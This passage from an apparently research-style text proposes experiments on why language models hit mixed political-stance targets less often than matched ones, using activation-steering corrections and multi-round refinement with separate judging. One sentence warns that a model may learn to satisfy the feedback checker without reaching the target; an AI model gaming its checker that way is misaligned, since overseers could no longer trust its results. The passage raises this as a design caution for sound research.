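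Researchers could also use the correction to test what causes the gap in models whose activations they can change. Pan and colleagues measure the overlap between the directions and adjust each push to cancel it. With two overlapping directions, a mixed target then needs larger pushes than a matched one, as calculated earlier. If the correction helped mixed targets much more than matched ones, the overlap would be a likely cause of the gap. A default leaning would still make right-wing targets harder to reach after the correction.

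### Adding refinement rounds

To study refinement, researchers would start with the first answers from the four combinations and give three groups of models five rounds each. One group would revise a single text that covers both issues, and another would revise a separate text on each issue. The third would write a new answer from scratch each round, as a control for the extra attempts. Every case should stay in the results for all five rounds, because dropping the successful ones would leave only the hardest cases in the later rounds.

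After each round, the researchers would record per-issue accuracy, joint accuracy, and how many wrong answers the revision repaired and how many right ones it broke. They would also need to know whether a right answer broke in the same round in which the model repaired the other one. The views make different predictions about those breakages:

- **Conflicting signals:** Right answers break more often when the model has just repaired the other half of a mixed target. This happens mainly when both issues are in the same text.
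- **Default leanings:** Answers that oppose the default break more often, in matched and mixed targets alike and in separate texts too.
- **Measurement:** The difference between matched and mixed targets disappears when another judge scores the same answers.

The judge that scores the results should not be the checker that writes the feedback, or the model may learn to satisfy the checker without reaching the target. People should also review a sample of the feedback from each round, since the quality of the feedback can fall quickly. In *The Counterexample Game*, 69% of the first objections to a definition were valid, compared with 42–50% of the second and third and 17–30% of the sixth to tenth. If feedback on political stances got worse at that rate, accuracy could fall over the rounds for both matched and mixed targets, even if conflict between the positions had no effect.
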